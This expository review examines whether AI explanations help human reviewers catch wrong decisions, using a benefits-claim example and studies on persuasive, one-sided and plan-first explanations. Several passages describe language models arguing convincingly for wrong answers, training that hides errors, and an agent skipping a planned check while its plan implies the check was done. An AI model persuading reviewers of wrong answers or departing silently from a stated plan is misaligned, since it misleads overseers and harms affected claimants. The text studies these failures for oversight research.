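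The experiment probably exaggerates how misleading such explanations are. The researchers told participants that a different AI would "check the answer", but had instructed the model to justify it. The model sometimes objected anyway. This group also couldn't open the article. An explanation that people knew to be one-sided might mislead them less, and so might one that gave the case for and against the answer. But an agency could easily make the same mistake by asking a model to explain each proposal and presenting the result to caseworkers as a check.

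Passages also have a weakness, because the search that found them used the AI system's answer and could miss a paragraph that contradicted it in different words. When answers summarised several parts of an article, people did somewhat better with the full text than with the passages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Missing paragraphs may also explain the high false-alarm rate, since people may reject an answer when its support is in the article but not in the three paragraphs they see.

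### A test on court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to casework. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's review is often the only protection against a bad claim. Staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

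They then built an assistant that writes a short justification for each requirement. A language model first picks out quotes and tables from the case file. Ordinary code searches the original documents for each one and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the remaining evidence to recommend whether the requirement is satisfied, with a link to each quote in the file. For example, a justification might include the date the debtor last paid, 4 December 2022, and the sentence in the complaint that gives this date.

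The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The biggest improvements were on requirements that involved searching through many pages for a particular fact. For instance, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors when checking whether the file supported the balance of the debt.

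The gain in accuracy is not the same as a gain in errors caught. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Type of defect | Cases with the defect | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Requires an amended complaint | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The assistant clearly helped students notice when a creditor was claiming too much money. For the other two types of defect, each group caught nearly the same number, and the improvement came mostly from rejecting fewer valid cases. That improvement is still useful, but an agency that wants a review to protect claimants should not treat the 5.3 points as a measure of protection.

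The study also can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The assistant alone was 87% to 98% accurate, depending on the requirement, so students could have improved just by accepting its recommendations. There is some evidence that they did more than this, because they corrected most of the assistant's mistakes and were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without the assistant got right.

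Searching for each quote in the original file is an easy way to catch invented evidence, and a benefits agency could copy this method. But the search confirms only that the quote exists. The line showing 1,450 a month would pass because it is in the payroll file, and the caseworker would still have to confirm whose record it is.

### Justifications that a machine can check

People often skip checking a justification, so it would help if a machine could do it. One approach is to write the justification as a set of instructions and see whether following them leads to the same answer. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, calls this an executable explanation. A language model solves a problem and writes out the steps, without the final answer or any intermediate results. A separate program, which sees the steps but not the original problem, then tries to carry them out. Yang counts the explanation as trustworthy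 if the program reaches the correct answer.

This worked well for mathematics and badly for questions that depend on outside facts. For school-level arithmetic problems that the model had solved correctly, the program also reached the right answer about 98% of the time. The figure was about 95% for harder competition mathematics, but only about 39% for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. According to Yang, this is because the steps can't contain all the facts that a reader would have to look up.

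The test is also less useful in a live review than these figures suggest. Yang could compare the result with a known correct answer, but a caseworker doesn't have one and could learn only whether the program and the system gave the same answer. Faulty steps can lead both to the same wrong answer. In the benefits case, the steps would be to take the earnings on the payroll record, compare them with the limit and stop the payment if they are higher. Any program that followed these steps with the same record would reach the same answer as the system. Part of the program is also a language model, which may interpret the steps incorrectly.

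A formal proof is stricter. Each line has to follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic, and a simple program can check every line without understanding the subject. The argument in the benefits case is easy to write in this form, with c for the claimant:

Earnings(c) > 1,300

For every person x, if Earnings(x) > 1,300, then Stop(x)

Therefore Stop(c)

A proof checker would accept this proof even though the payment is wrong. The checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the first two lines, but not that either line is true. The second line also leaves out the exception for new jobs. The agency could add "and no exception applies to x", but the proof would then need another line stating that no exception applies to the claimant, and somebody would have to check whether that is true.

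Most administrative decisions are hard to prove formally because the facts and exceptions are difficult to establish, even though the logic is usually short. Many rules also contain terms that need judgement, such as "good reason" for missing an appointment. Since the 1980s, researchers have developed logics that allow a conclusion to be withdrawn when an exception is found, and Verheij describes how researchers in AI and law adopted them. These logics are closer to how caseworkers reason, but their conclusions still depend on how complete the file is.

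Medical and credit decisions have further problems. A doctor considering tetracycline for a child with a dangerous infection has to weigh stained teeth against the risk of death, and logic alone can't determine how much weight to give each. A proof could show that a lender's formula gives an applicant a score of 540, but not that the applicant will repay, which nobody can verify in advance.

A computer can still check some parts of these decisions. In the Los Angeles cases, once a reviewer has confirmed the date of the last payment, a computer can work out whether the creditor sued within the four-year limit. In the benefits case, a few lines of code could look up the limit in force on the date of the decision and compare the identity numbers on the claim and the payroll record.

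## Explanations that persuade without informing

Caseworkers have to judge whatever a computer can't check, usually with an explanation on the screen. The explanation may help them tell right proposals from wrong ones, or it may only make them more willing to agree. An experiment that measures only agreement can't distinguish between these effects.

### What the auditors' experiment measured

In 1995, Ye and Johnson gave 20 practising auditors traces, justifications and strategic explanations for the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system, and measured how the auditors' beliefs about those conclusions changed. Explanations made the system's advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

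Belief change measures acceptance, so Ye and Johnson's results don't establish that reviewers should get justifications. If a justification had persuaded an auditor of a wrong conclusion, that would have counted in the justification's favour. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and can't readily be verified. Reviewers in those fields also have the least protection against a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

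Measuring whether an explanation informs people takes two numbers. Let *a* be the share of right proposals that reviewers accept and *b* the share of wrong proposals that they accept. A purely persuasive explanation raises both, while an informative one widens the gap between them. If a share *p* of all proposals are wrong, then

agreement = (1 − p)a + pb

accuracy = (1 − p)a + p(1 − b)

Suppose that 5% of the benefits system's proposals are wrong and that caseworkers accept 80% of proposals, whether right or wrong. If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept 90% of both, the agency would see the accuracy of review rise from 77% to 86%. But caseworkers would stop only 10% of the wrong proposals, down from 20%, so the review would protect half as many of the claimants who need it.

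### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured both sides of this with more than 1,500 people, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI system was about as accurate as an unaided person. Everyone who had the system's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

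On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights on the words supporting the recommendation were right 88% of the time. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommendation tended to help people when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which the averages don't show.

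The book reviews were an exception: explanations made people about 5% more accurate on reviews the system got wrong. Most people could already get those reviews right unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to distrust the system after seeing it make obvious errors.

The logic questions show why an explanation can fail to inform. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, matching the tone and length of a test-preparation book's explanations for the correct ones. Such an argument reads much the same whether the option is right or wrong, so it does little to help the reader tell which it is. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing". Fok and Weld, who both worked on this study, later argued that explanations help only when they let people check the answer.

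Language models can now write such arguments for any answer, in any tone. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the model more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

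Explanations can also persuade by appearing to corroborate a decision. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some saw what the system had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these people followed the system more, although the researchers had set it to be right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference.

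Written explanations improved accuracy in this experiment by making people agree with the system more often, which was enough because the system was right three times out of four. In the benefits case, if the system had found both the payroll record and a tax record by name, both could belong to the same wrong person. A tax record that also showed 1,450 a month would still look like strong confirmation of the payroll record.

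An explanation can distract reviewers from the evidence even if it doesn't persuade them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of people considering AI advice on a shift plan. When explanations were on the screen, participants looked more at the explanations and less at the plan. They liked having the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or less of the advice. A caseworker with a few minutes per claim might likewise spend them reading the system's paragraph about the payroll record and never open the record.

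### Arguments for and against the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations mislead people less when they present both sides, using questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

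Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc argument that the answer was right, and post-hoc arguments for and against it. The gap in the table is the difference between the two acceptance rates. "False trust" is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

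| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

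(The published accuracy figures differ by up to about a point from what the acceptance rates imply.)

Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", and conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this conclusion, because people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. People were as accurate with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, and the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was just as wide.

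The paper also states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in its table false trust is highest with no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other four groups came from the same population. The one-sided argument does look bad in another respect, since it is the only explanation with which people accepted more wrong answers than with the answer alone.

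People who saw arguments for and against accepted right and wrong answers each about 7 percentage points less often than people who saw the trace. If caseworkers behaved like these participants and 50 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, caseworkers with reasoning traces would reject about 23 of the wrong proposals and 238 of the right ones. With arguments for and against, they would reject about 27 of the wrong proposals and 307 of the right ones. Four more claimants would keep payments they were entitled to, but caseworkers would also reject 69 more correct proposals. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for an agency where a rejection only leads to a second look at the file, but not where a rejection is final.

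All of these results come from small samples. The drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is based on roughly 100 judgements in each group, and the report includes no significance tests. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a 21-point drop to a 7-point rise. This interval is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that each person's judgements are independent. The evidence that people who saw the trace accepted more right answers is somewhat stronger.

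Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the trace in 56.5% of cases. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). An agency that surveyed its caseworkers about which explanations they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

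Two-sided explanations may also suit some reviewers better than others. People who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they saw arguments on both sides, compared with 47.4% when they saw only the answer. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with both sides (61.5%), though few judgements fell into this category. Perhaps an invented objection can make someone doubt a correct judgement.

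The objections in this experiment were often weak. For one integral that the model had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong halfway through, but gave no evidence that the model had made any of them. In the benefits case, the equivalent would be "payroll files sometimes contain errors", which applies to every claim and doesn't help the caseworker judge this one. "The identity number on the record differs from the one on the claim" would be a useful objection, because the numbers would differ only if something had gone wrong.

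Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar idea five years earlier. One of their designs highlighted evidence for the system's top two answers, and another did this only when the system's confidence was low. The second design made people less likely to follow the system when it was unsure. Neither design made people's final decisions significantly more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts the system's answer still has to find the right one.

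### A score that agreement can't raise

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number for comparing explanations by how informative they are, regardless of how persuasive they are. This number, called balanced verifiability, measures how well a justification lets a rater (a person or another model) judge whether an answer is correct.

A rater first judges the answer without seeing the justification. Both the answer and the verdict can be right or wrong, which gives four possible cases. The score is then based on verdicts on the same answers when the justification is shown.

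| The answer is | Verdict without the justification | What a good justification does | Share judged correctly with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept (a mistake) | Exposes the error | v₁ |
| Wrong | Reject | Leaves the error visible | v₂ |
| Right | Reject (a mistake) | Shows that the answer is right | v₃ |
| Right | Accept | Raises no false doubts | v₄ |

The score is the plain average of the four shares:

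balanced verifiability = ¼(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A rater who accepts every answer is correct about all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so the shares of correct verdicts in the four cells are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the score is 0.5. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same rater would have an ordinary accuracy of 90%. Rejecting everything also scores 0.5 (1, 1, 0, 0), as does ignoring the justification and repeating the earlier verdict (0, 1, 0, 1). To score above 0.5, a rater's verdicts with the justification have to be right more often than wrong when each cell counts equally, and a uniform shift towards agreement cannot achieve that.

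Zhu and colleagues calculated the score for seven language models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions, using three other models as raters. More accurate models often scored lower. On school-level arithmetic, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time and scored 0.80, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. The difference in score came almost entirely from wrong answers. When the raters had wrongly accepted an answer shown without its justification, seeing Llama's justification led them to the correct verdict 60% of the time, while seeing DeepSeek's did so only 7% of the time.

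The pattern isn't universal. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and still had the highest score of the seven, 0.83.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. One stage, preference optimisation, trains a model to give responses that evaluators prefer. For one model, Tulu, this stage raised accuracy on school-level arithmetic from 66% to 82% but lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.82. The score fell most on wrong answers that the raters had already accepted. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made every response more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. This is plausible, though the drop is small and the next stage of training reversed about half of it.

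Accurate models may also score low because of which errors they make. A model that gets 98% of 200 questions right leaves only four errors to study, and these are likely to be the hardest to detect whatever the justification looks like. The score accounts for this only partly, by separating errors that raters caught unaided from those they didn't. A better test would compare similar errors by weak and strong models.

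It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. Nineteen students judged some of the competition answers and were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of four judgements out of 152. These students could often work out the answer themselves, so the justifications had little to add. The model raters agreed only moderately with the students.

### Both sides in an auditor's memo

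Human explanations have similar problems. Auditors routinely write memos to justify their judgements, and more senior auditors review them. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared three memo formats using the case of a real company that had experienced fraud. The auditors judged how likely the company's control environment (its general arrangements for keeping staff and managers honest) was to prevent fraud.

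One group of auditors wrote a supporting memo, which argues for the conclusion, and a second wrote a balanced memo, which covers both sides. A third wrote a component memo, which splits the task into parts and gives the important positive and negative evidence on each. The third group rated the company's controls as more likely to prevent fraud than the other two groups did, even though the component memo seems the most careful of the three.

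Agoglia and colleagues traced this to the mix of evidence. Most of the evidence about a company's controls may be positive even when somebody is committing fraud. Working through the parts one at a time drew the auditors' attention to more of those positive points. The choice of memo could also affect the judgement of the auditors who reviewed the work.

A two-sided explanation that gives each point equal space can hide the one that matters most. In the benefits case, a part-by-part review might report that the claim form was complete, the payroll file was up to date, the figure was legible, the limit was current and the arithmetic was correct. It might then list one negative point, that the system matched the record by name alone. Five points to one looks like a strong case for stopping the payment, but the negative point could make the other five irrelevant.

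### Signs of a one-sided explanation

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) studied one-sided explanations by telling language models to convince an audience that a wrong answer was right. For common-sense questions, people's average rating of how convincing the wrong answer was rose from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5 after they read GPT-4's explanation. With explanations from two other models, it rose by about 0.1 or less.

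The researchers then used another model to check the explanations for ten persuasive techniques. The table lists the six most common in GPT-4's explanations for the common-sense questions, with invented equivalents for the benefits case.

| Technique | Share of explanations | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Playing up advantages over the alternatives | 90% | "Excess earnings fit the payroll data better than any other account." |
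| Selecting the evidence | 79% | Cites the matching name and leaves out the identity number |
| Selecting how to present the facts | 67% | Gives the highest month's earnings without the yearly average |
| Building a detailed scenario | 63% | "The claimant probably took on extra shifts and forgot to report them." |
| Changing the question | 48% | Asks whether the payroll record is over the limit, instead of whether the claimant is |
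| Overstating confidence | 38% | "The claimant is clearly over the limit." |

Changing the question may be the easiest technique to miss. It was also the most common, at over 90%, in a second task where the models had to misdescribe how two sentences were related. In one example, the first sentence described two boys throwing pebbles into water, and the second repeated this with less detail. The second plainly follows from the first, but GPT-4 argued that it didn't because it was not a comprehensive summary, which the task did not require.

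These frequencies probably overstate what a caseworker would see, because Ajwani and colleagues prompted the model to make a one-sided case. For the common-sense questions, they also told it not to acknowledge that other options were possible. They counted the techniques only in explanations of wrong answers, and expect that models use them for right answers too. A confident tone or a missing alternative is therefore a sign of advocacy, but the answer may still be right. The caseworker should look for what the explanation left out, and shouldn't reject the proposal on style alone.

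A more direct test is to imagine that the proposal is wrong and ask which sentences of the explanation would have to change. If the payroll record belonged to someone else, the system's justification could still state the purpose of the benefit, the limit of 1,300 and the figure of 1,450. Nothing in it depends on whose record it is, so however well it reads, it gives the caseworker no evidence that the record is the right one.

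### Remedies and their measured effects

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. The table gives the measured effects of several remedies from both groups, and of changes to the explanations themselves. All score changes are in balanced verifiability and come from model raters.

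| Remedy | Source | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for and against | Palod and colleagues | Wrong answers accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, which could be chance |
| Evidence for the top two answers | Bansal and colleagues | No significant gain in accuracy |
| Clearer or simpler wording | Zhu and colleagues | Score changed by between −0.080 and +0.043 |
| Wording that expresses uncertainty | Zhu and colleagues | Score usually rose by less than 0.02 |
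| Comparison with other answers to the same question | Zhu and colleagues | Score rose by 0.024 to 0.083 in mathematics, with no consistent gain on factual questions |
| Fact-checking by a stronger model | Zhu and colleagues | Score rose by 0.026 to 0.086 on factual questions |
| Written reasons for disagreeing | Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* | People agreed with the system more |

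Rewording did little because it added nothing that the rater could use. Expressions of uncertainty could have helped if the models' confidence had indicated when they were likely to be wrong. But making every justification sound uncertain generally worked as well as doing so only for the least confident ones, which suggests that the models' confidence was a poor guide to their errors.

The two methods that gave consistent gains both added information from outside the original justification. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers and rewrote the justification to show where they differed. This would not help in the benefits case, because if the agency ran its system ten times on the same claim, every run would search by name, find the same record and produce the same answer.

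For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the justification, and the rater saw a note beside any doubtful claim explaining what was wrong. This is closer to what the caseworker needs, but an agency that had a much better model for checking would probably use it to make the proposals in the first place. The outside information can also come from something simpler than a model, such as the identity number on the payroll record. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources without an explanation cut the acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, more than the two-sided arguments did.

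The last row of the table shows that a remedy that seems likely to encourage careful thought can backfire. Many organisations ask staff to write down their reasons for overriding a system. Jones and colleagues found that this made people agree with the system more in every condition tested. They also found some evidence that asking for reasons only for overrides led to better decisions than asking every time, as it might if the system's advice is usually good. But a caseworker who can approve a proposal with one click and must write a paragraph to reject it has a reason to approve doubtful ones. Asking for reasons in every case removes that imbalance, though in the same experiment it did not improve people's decisions when they had the system's advice.

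## Using an account of the system's strategy

Most of the explanations in these experiments were either arguments for an answer or lists of the steps that led to it. A caseworker cannot learn from either kind which checks the system never considered. A strategic explanation can show this, but only if the system has some representation of its own plan.

### Strategy hidden in the order of the rules

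MYCIN's strategy was to establish that the patient had an infection, then that the infection was meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then to consider particular bacteria. This was sensible, but nobody had written it down, so Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing a diagram of the rules and listing the order in which MYCIN settled its goals.

Much of MYCIN's strategy came from the order of the conditions inside each rule. In one rule about alcoholism, for example, the condition that the patient is over 17 comes before the condition about drinking. The age condition is there to spare the user a pointless question about a child, though it looks like medical evidence. MYCIN had no record of this purpose, so its explanations couldn't include it.

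Other parts of the order had no purpose. When several rules were relevant to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order the developers had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A physician watching the questions appear couldn't tell which parts of the order were deliberate.

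### How NEOMYCIN could say why it was asking

Clancey and Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in *NEOMYCIN* to separate the strategy from the medicine. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how the new program explained itself. Its strategy consisted of 30 tasks and 74 metarules. A task is a goal in diagnosis, such as testing a hypothesis. A metarule is a method for carrying out a task, with a condition that determines when it applies and an action to take. None of the tasks or metarules refers to medicine. The metarules looked up medical facts, such as the link between fever and infection, which were stored separately.

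In one consultation, the patient is Mary, a 42-year-old woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN displays a question about whether she has a fever, and the physician types WHY. The reply is that the question helps determine whether Mary has an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Ten questions later, another question is whether a biopsy has ever found granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue). The explanation is that this helps determine whether she has tuberculosis, which granulomas would make more likely. Both questions come from the task of testing a hypothesis, but the first comes from a metarule for strong evidence and the second from one for weaker evidence.

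As in MYCIN, the physician can use WHY to move up and HOW to move down, but through tasks instead of medical goals. The reply to HOW lists what the program has done for a task, what it is doing now and what it will do next. The physician can also ask for an abstract version, which gives only the general principle, without the patient or her symptoms.

These explanations were faithful because the metarules controlled the consultation. NEOMYCIN recorded each task it started and each metarule that succeeded, and built its replies from this record. The explanations failed wherever part of the strategy was still written in ordinary code, so the developers rewrote two such functions, for acquiring data and applying medical rules, as tasks and metarules.

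NEOMYCIN still couldn't justify its metarules or explain their order, and Clancey admits that the order of some of them was arbitrary. Trials also showed that people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. A new caseworker who doesn't know what a payroll record can prove would probably learn little from being told that the system checks payroll first.

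Southwick built a simpler version, which announces each topic as the system reaches it. In his example, a benefit claim, the system announces that it is trying to show that a man called John is unemployed, asks two questions and reports that it has succeeded. It then turns to whether he is eligible for benefit and displays the two ways to establish this, through a pension or a supplementary allowance. Someone who knows of a third way could see at once that it is missing.

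### Faults that show up in the strategy

Suppose the benefits system displayed its strategy like this:

> The goal is to find a reason to end the claim. The system checks earnings, then savings, then household members, and stops at the first condition the claim fails.

A caseworker could find three faults here that would be hard to see in a trace.

The goal is wrong because the agency is supposed to decide whether the claimant qualifies. A system that only looks for reasons to end claims won't look for anything in the claimant's favour, such as the exception for people in the first three months of a new job. Each step in the trace could still be a reasonable way to pursue the wrong goal.

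The strategy's three checks also don't establish whose records the system has found. A reviewer can notice this gap more easily in a list of three checks than in a long trace.

Finally, the system stops too early. It proposes to end a claim at the first failed check because one disqualifying fact is enough. Each check can therefore end the claim by mistake, and no later check can correct it. If each of the three checks wrongly fails 2% of eligible claimants, and these mistakes are independent, the system will propose to stop the payments of 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of eligible claimants. If it had to confirm each failure from a second source, and this caught nine in ten of the mistakes, the figure would fall to about 0.6%. The trace of any one claim would look normal, with a check, a failure and a proposal.

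A strategic explanation can't show whether the system carried out its strategy correctly. The agency might fix all three faults and add a comparison of identity numbers. If the system then misread a digit and accepted the wrong record, the description of its strategy would be the same as if it had read the number correctly.

### Summaries of a learned strategy

NEOMYCIN could state its strategy because people had written that strategy. An agent trained by reinforcement learning develops its own strategy by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The result is a policy, which selects an action in every situation (or "state") and may contain nothing that resembles a list of goals. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that attributions may show which inputs influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective.

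One solution is to show people examples of what the agent does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries that use a limited number of informative sequences to give an overview of a policy's strengths and weaknesses. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the sequences by finding the states where the choice of action matters most. They use the agent's action values, written Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The importance of a state is the highest action value minus the lowest:

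I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the agency had trained a benefits agent this way and gave it three possible actions. Its values for two claims might be:

| Claim | Continue the payment | Write to the claimant | Stop the payment | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant reports a new full-time job | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Payroll record matched by name alone | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

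A short summary would include the first claim and leave out the second, which is the one the caseworker needs to see. The agent gives the second claim low importance because its training did not penalise it for stopping the wrong person's payment. If it had learned to count that harm, the value of stopping might be −6 instead of 6, and the importance would be 5 − (−6) = 11. Amir and Amir recognise that a poor agent may not identify the states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the values of several agents. This would not help if all the agents had learned from the same faulty rewards.

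They tested their summaries with versions of the video game Pac-Man. Forty people watched five short clips of each of two agents and chose which one should play on their behalf. They picked the better agent more often when the clips showed important states than when they showed the start of play. Clips of important states also worked better than random clips, but the difference was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage over random clips held across all the pairs. Avoiding similar clips also helped people with the hardest pair.

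Clips from the start of play were especially misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to tell apart, apparently because the best agent took early risks that looked like mistakes. An agency that judged a system by how it handled its first few claims could be misled in the same way. People's confidence was also a poor guide to how well they chose. For one pair, they chose significantly better with the important clips than with random ones but were no more confident.

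Someone who can choose the better of two agents may still not know when either will fail. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier research that a few sequences cannot easily summarise a general policy. Summaries may be more useful for comparing an old version of a system with a new one. The agency could show caseworkers only the claims on which the two versions disagree. Researchers have proposed this method for comparing policies.

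Which explanations people find useful also depends on what they want to do with them. *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) evaluated descriptive, generative and causal explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning. People found each kind more or less useful depending on whether the task was to predict what an agent would do or to understand it. The causal explanations also had problems with faithfulness. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle a whole class of claims mainly needs to predict its behaviour, while someone investigating a wrong decision needs to understand it, so the agency shouldn't assume that one explanation will suit both. Perceived usefulness is also weak evidence that an explanation helps people catch errors, as the participants who liked one-sided arguments showed.

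### Plans written by language-model agents

A language-model agent can write out its plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studies an agent that shows people a step-by-step plan, lets them edit, add or split steps, and then turns each step into a specific action. In the benefits case, a caseworker could add the step "compare the identity numbers" before the agent had searched for anything.

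A plan is only a forecast, however. NEOMYCIN's tasks and metarules controlled what it did next, but a language model's plan is a piece of text that it may not follow. Baier and colleagues note that an agent may change its plan between deciding and acting, and that it may meet events its model of the world did not include. The reviewer therefore has to compare the plan with the log. For the benefits claim, the comparison might look like this:

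| Step in the plan | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the claimant's payroll record | A search by name, which returned one record | Done, by a method the plan did not specify |
| Confirm that the record is the claimant's | Nothing | Skipped |
| Compare the earnings with the limit | 1,450 compared with 1,300 | Done |
| Propose a decision | A proposal to stop the payment | Done without the confirmation |

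A caseworker who approved this plan and never looked at the log would have good reason to believe that the system had confirmed the claimant's identity. In this case, seeing the plan would be worse than seeing no explanation.

Some departures from a plan are justified. If the system found that the claimant had withdrawn the claim the week before, it would be right to abandon the earnings check. The caseworker should look for the cause of each departure, and treat a skipped check as still to be done if no cause is recorded.

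### Finding errors in plan-first reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for a language model's reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in every format, kept problems it solved correctly in all six, and planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes then looked for errors.

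In the table, "error located" is the share of people who chose the right step, out of those who chose any step in a solution with an error. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions in which people reported an error or couldn't rule one out.

| Format | Error located | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
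| Several attempts and a majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan first, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

(The other 10% of participants saw no difference between the formats or weren't sure.)

The plan-first format was the most popular, but people were much worse at locating errors in it than in plain step-by-step reasoning. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made people most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 of the 50 participants chose the plan-first format and only 4 chose the plain one.

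People noticed that something was wrong about as often with the plan as without it, in 23 of 24 plan-first solutions with errors and 22 of 24 plain ones. They found the faulty step less often with the plan, in 12 of 21 cases compared with 21 of 22 without it. This matters more for someone who has to correct the error than for a caseworker who only has to hold a payment decision for a second look. The false-alarm rates come from 5 of 26 and 2 of 26 correct solutions, a difference that could easily be chance.

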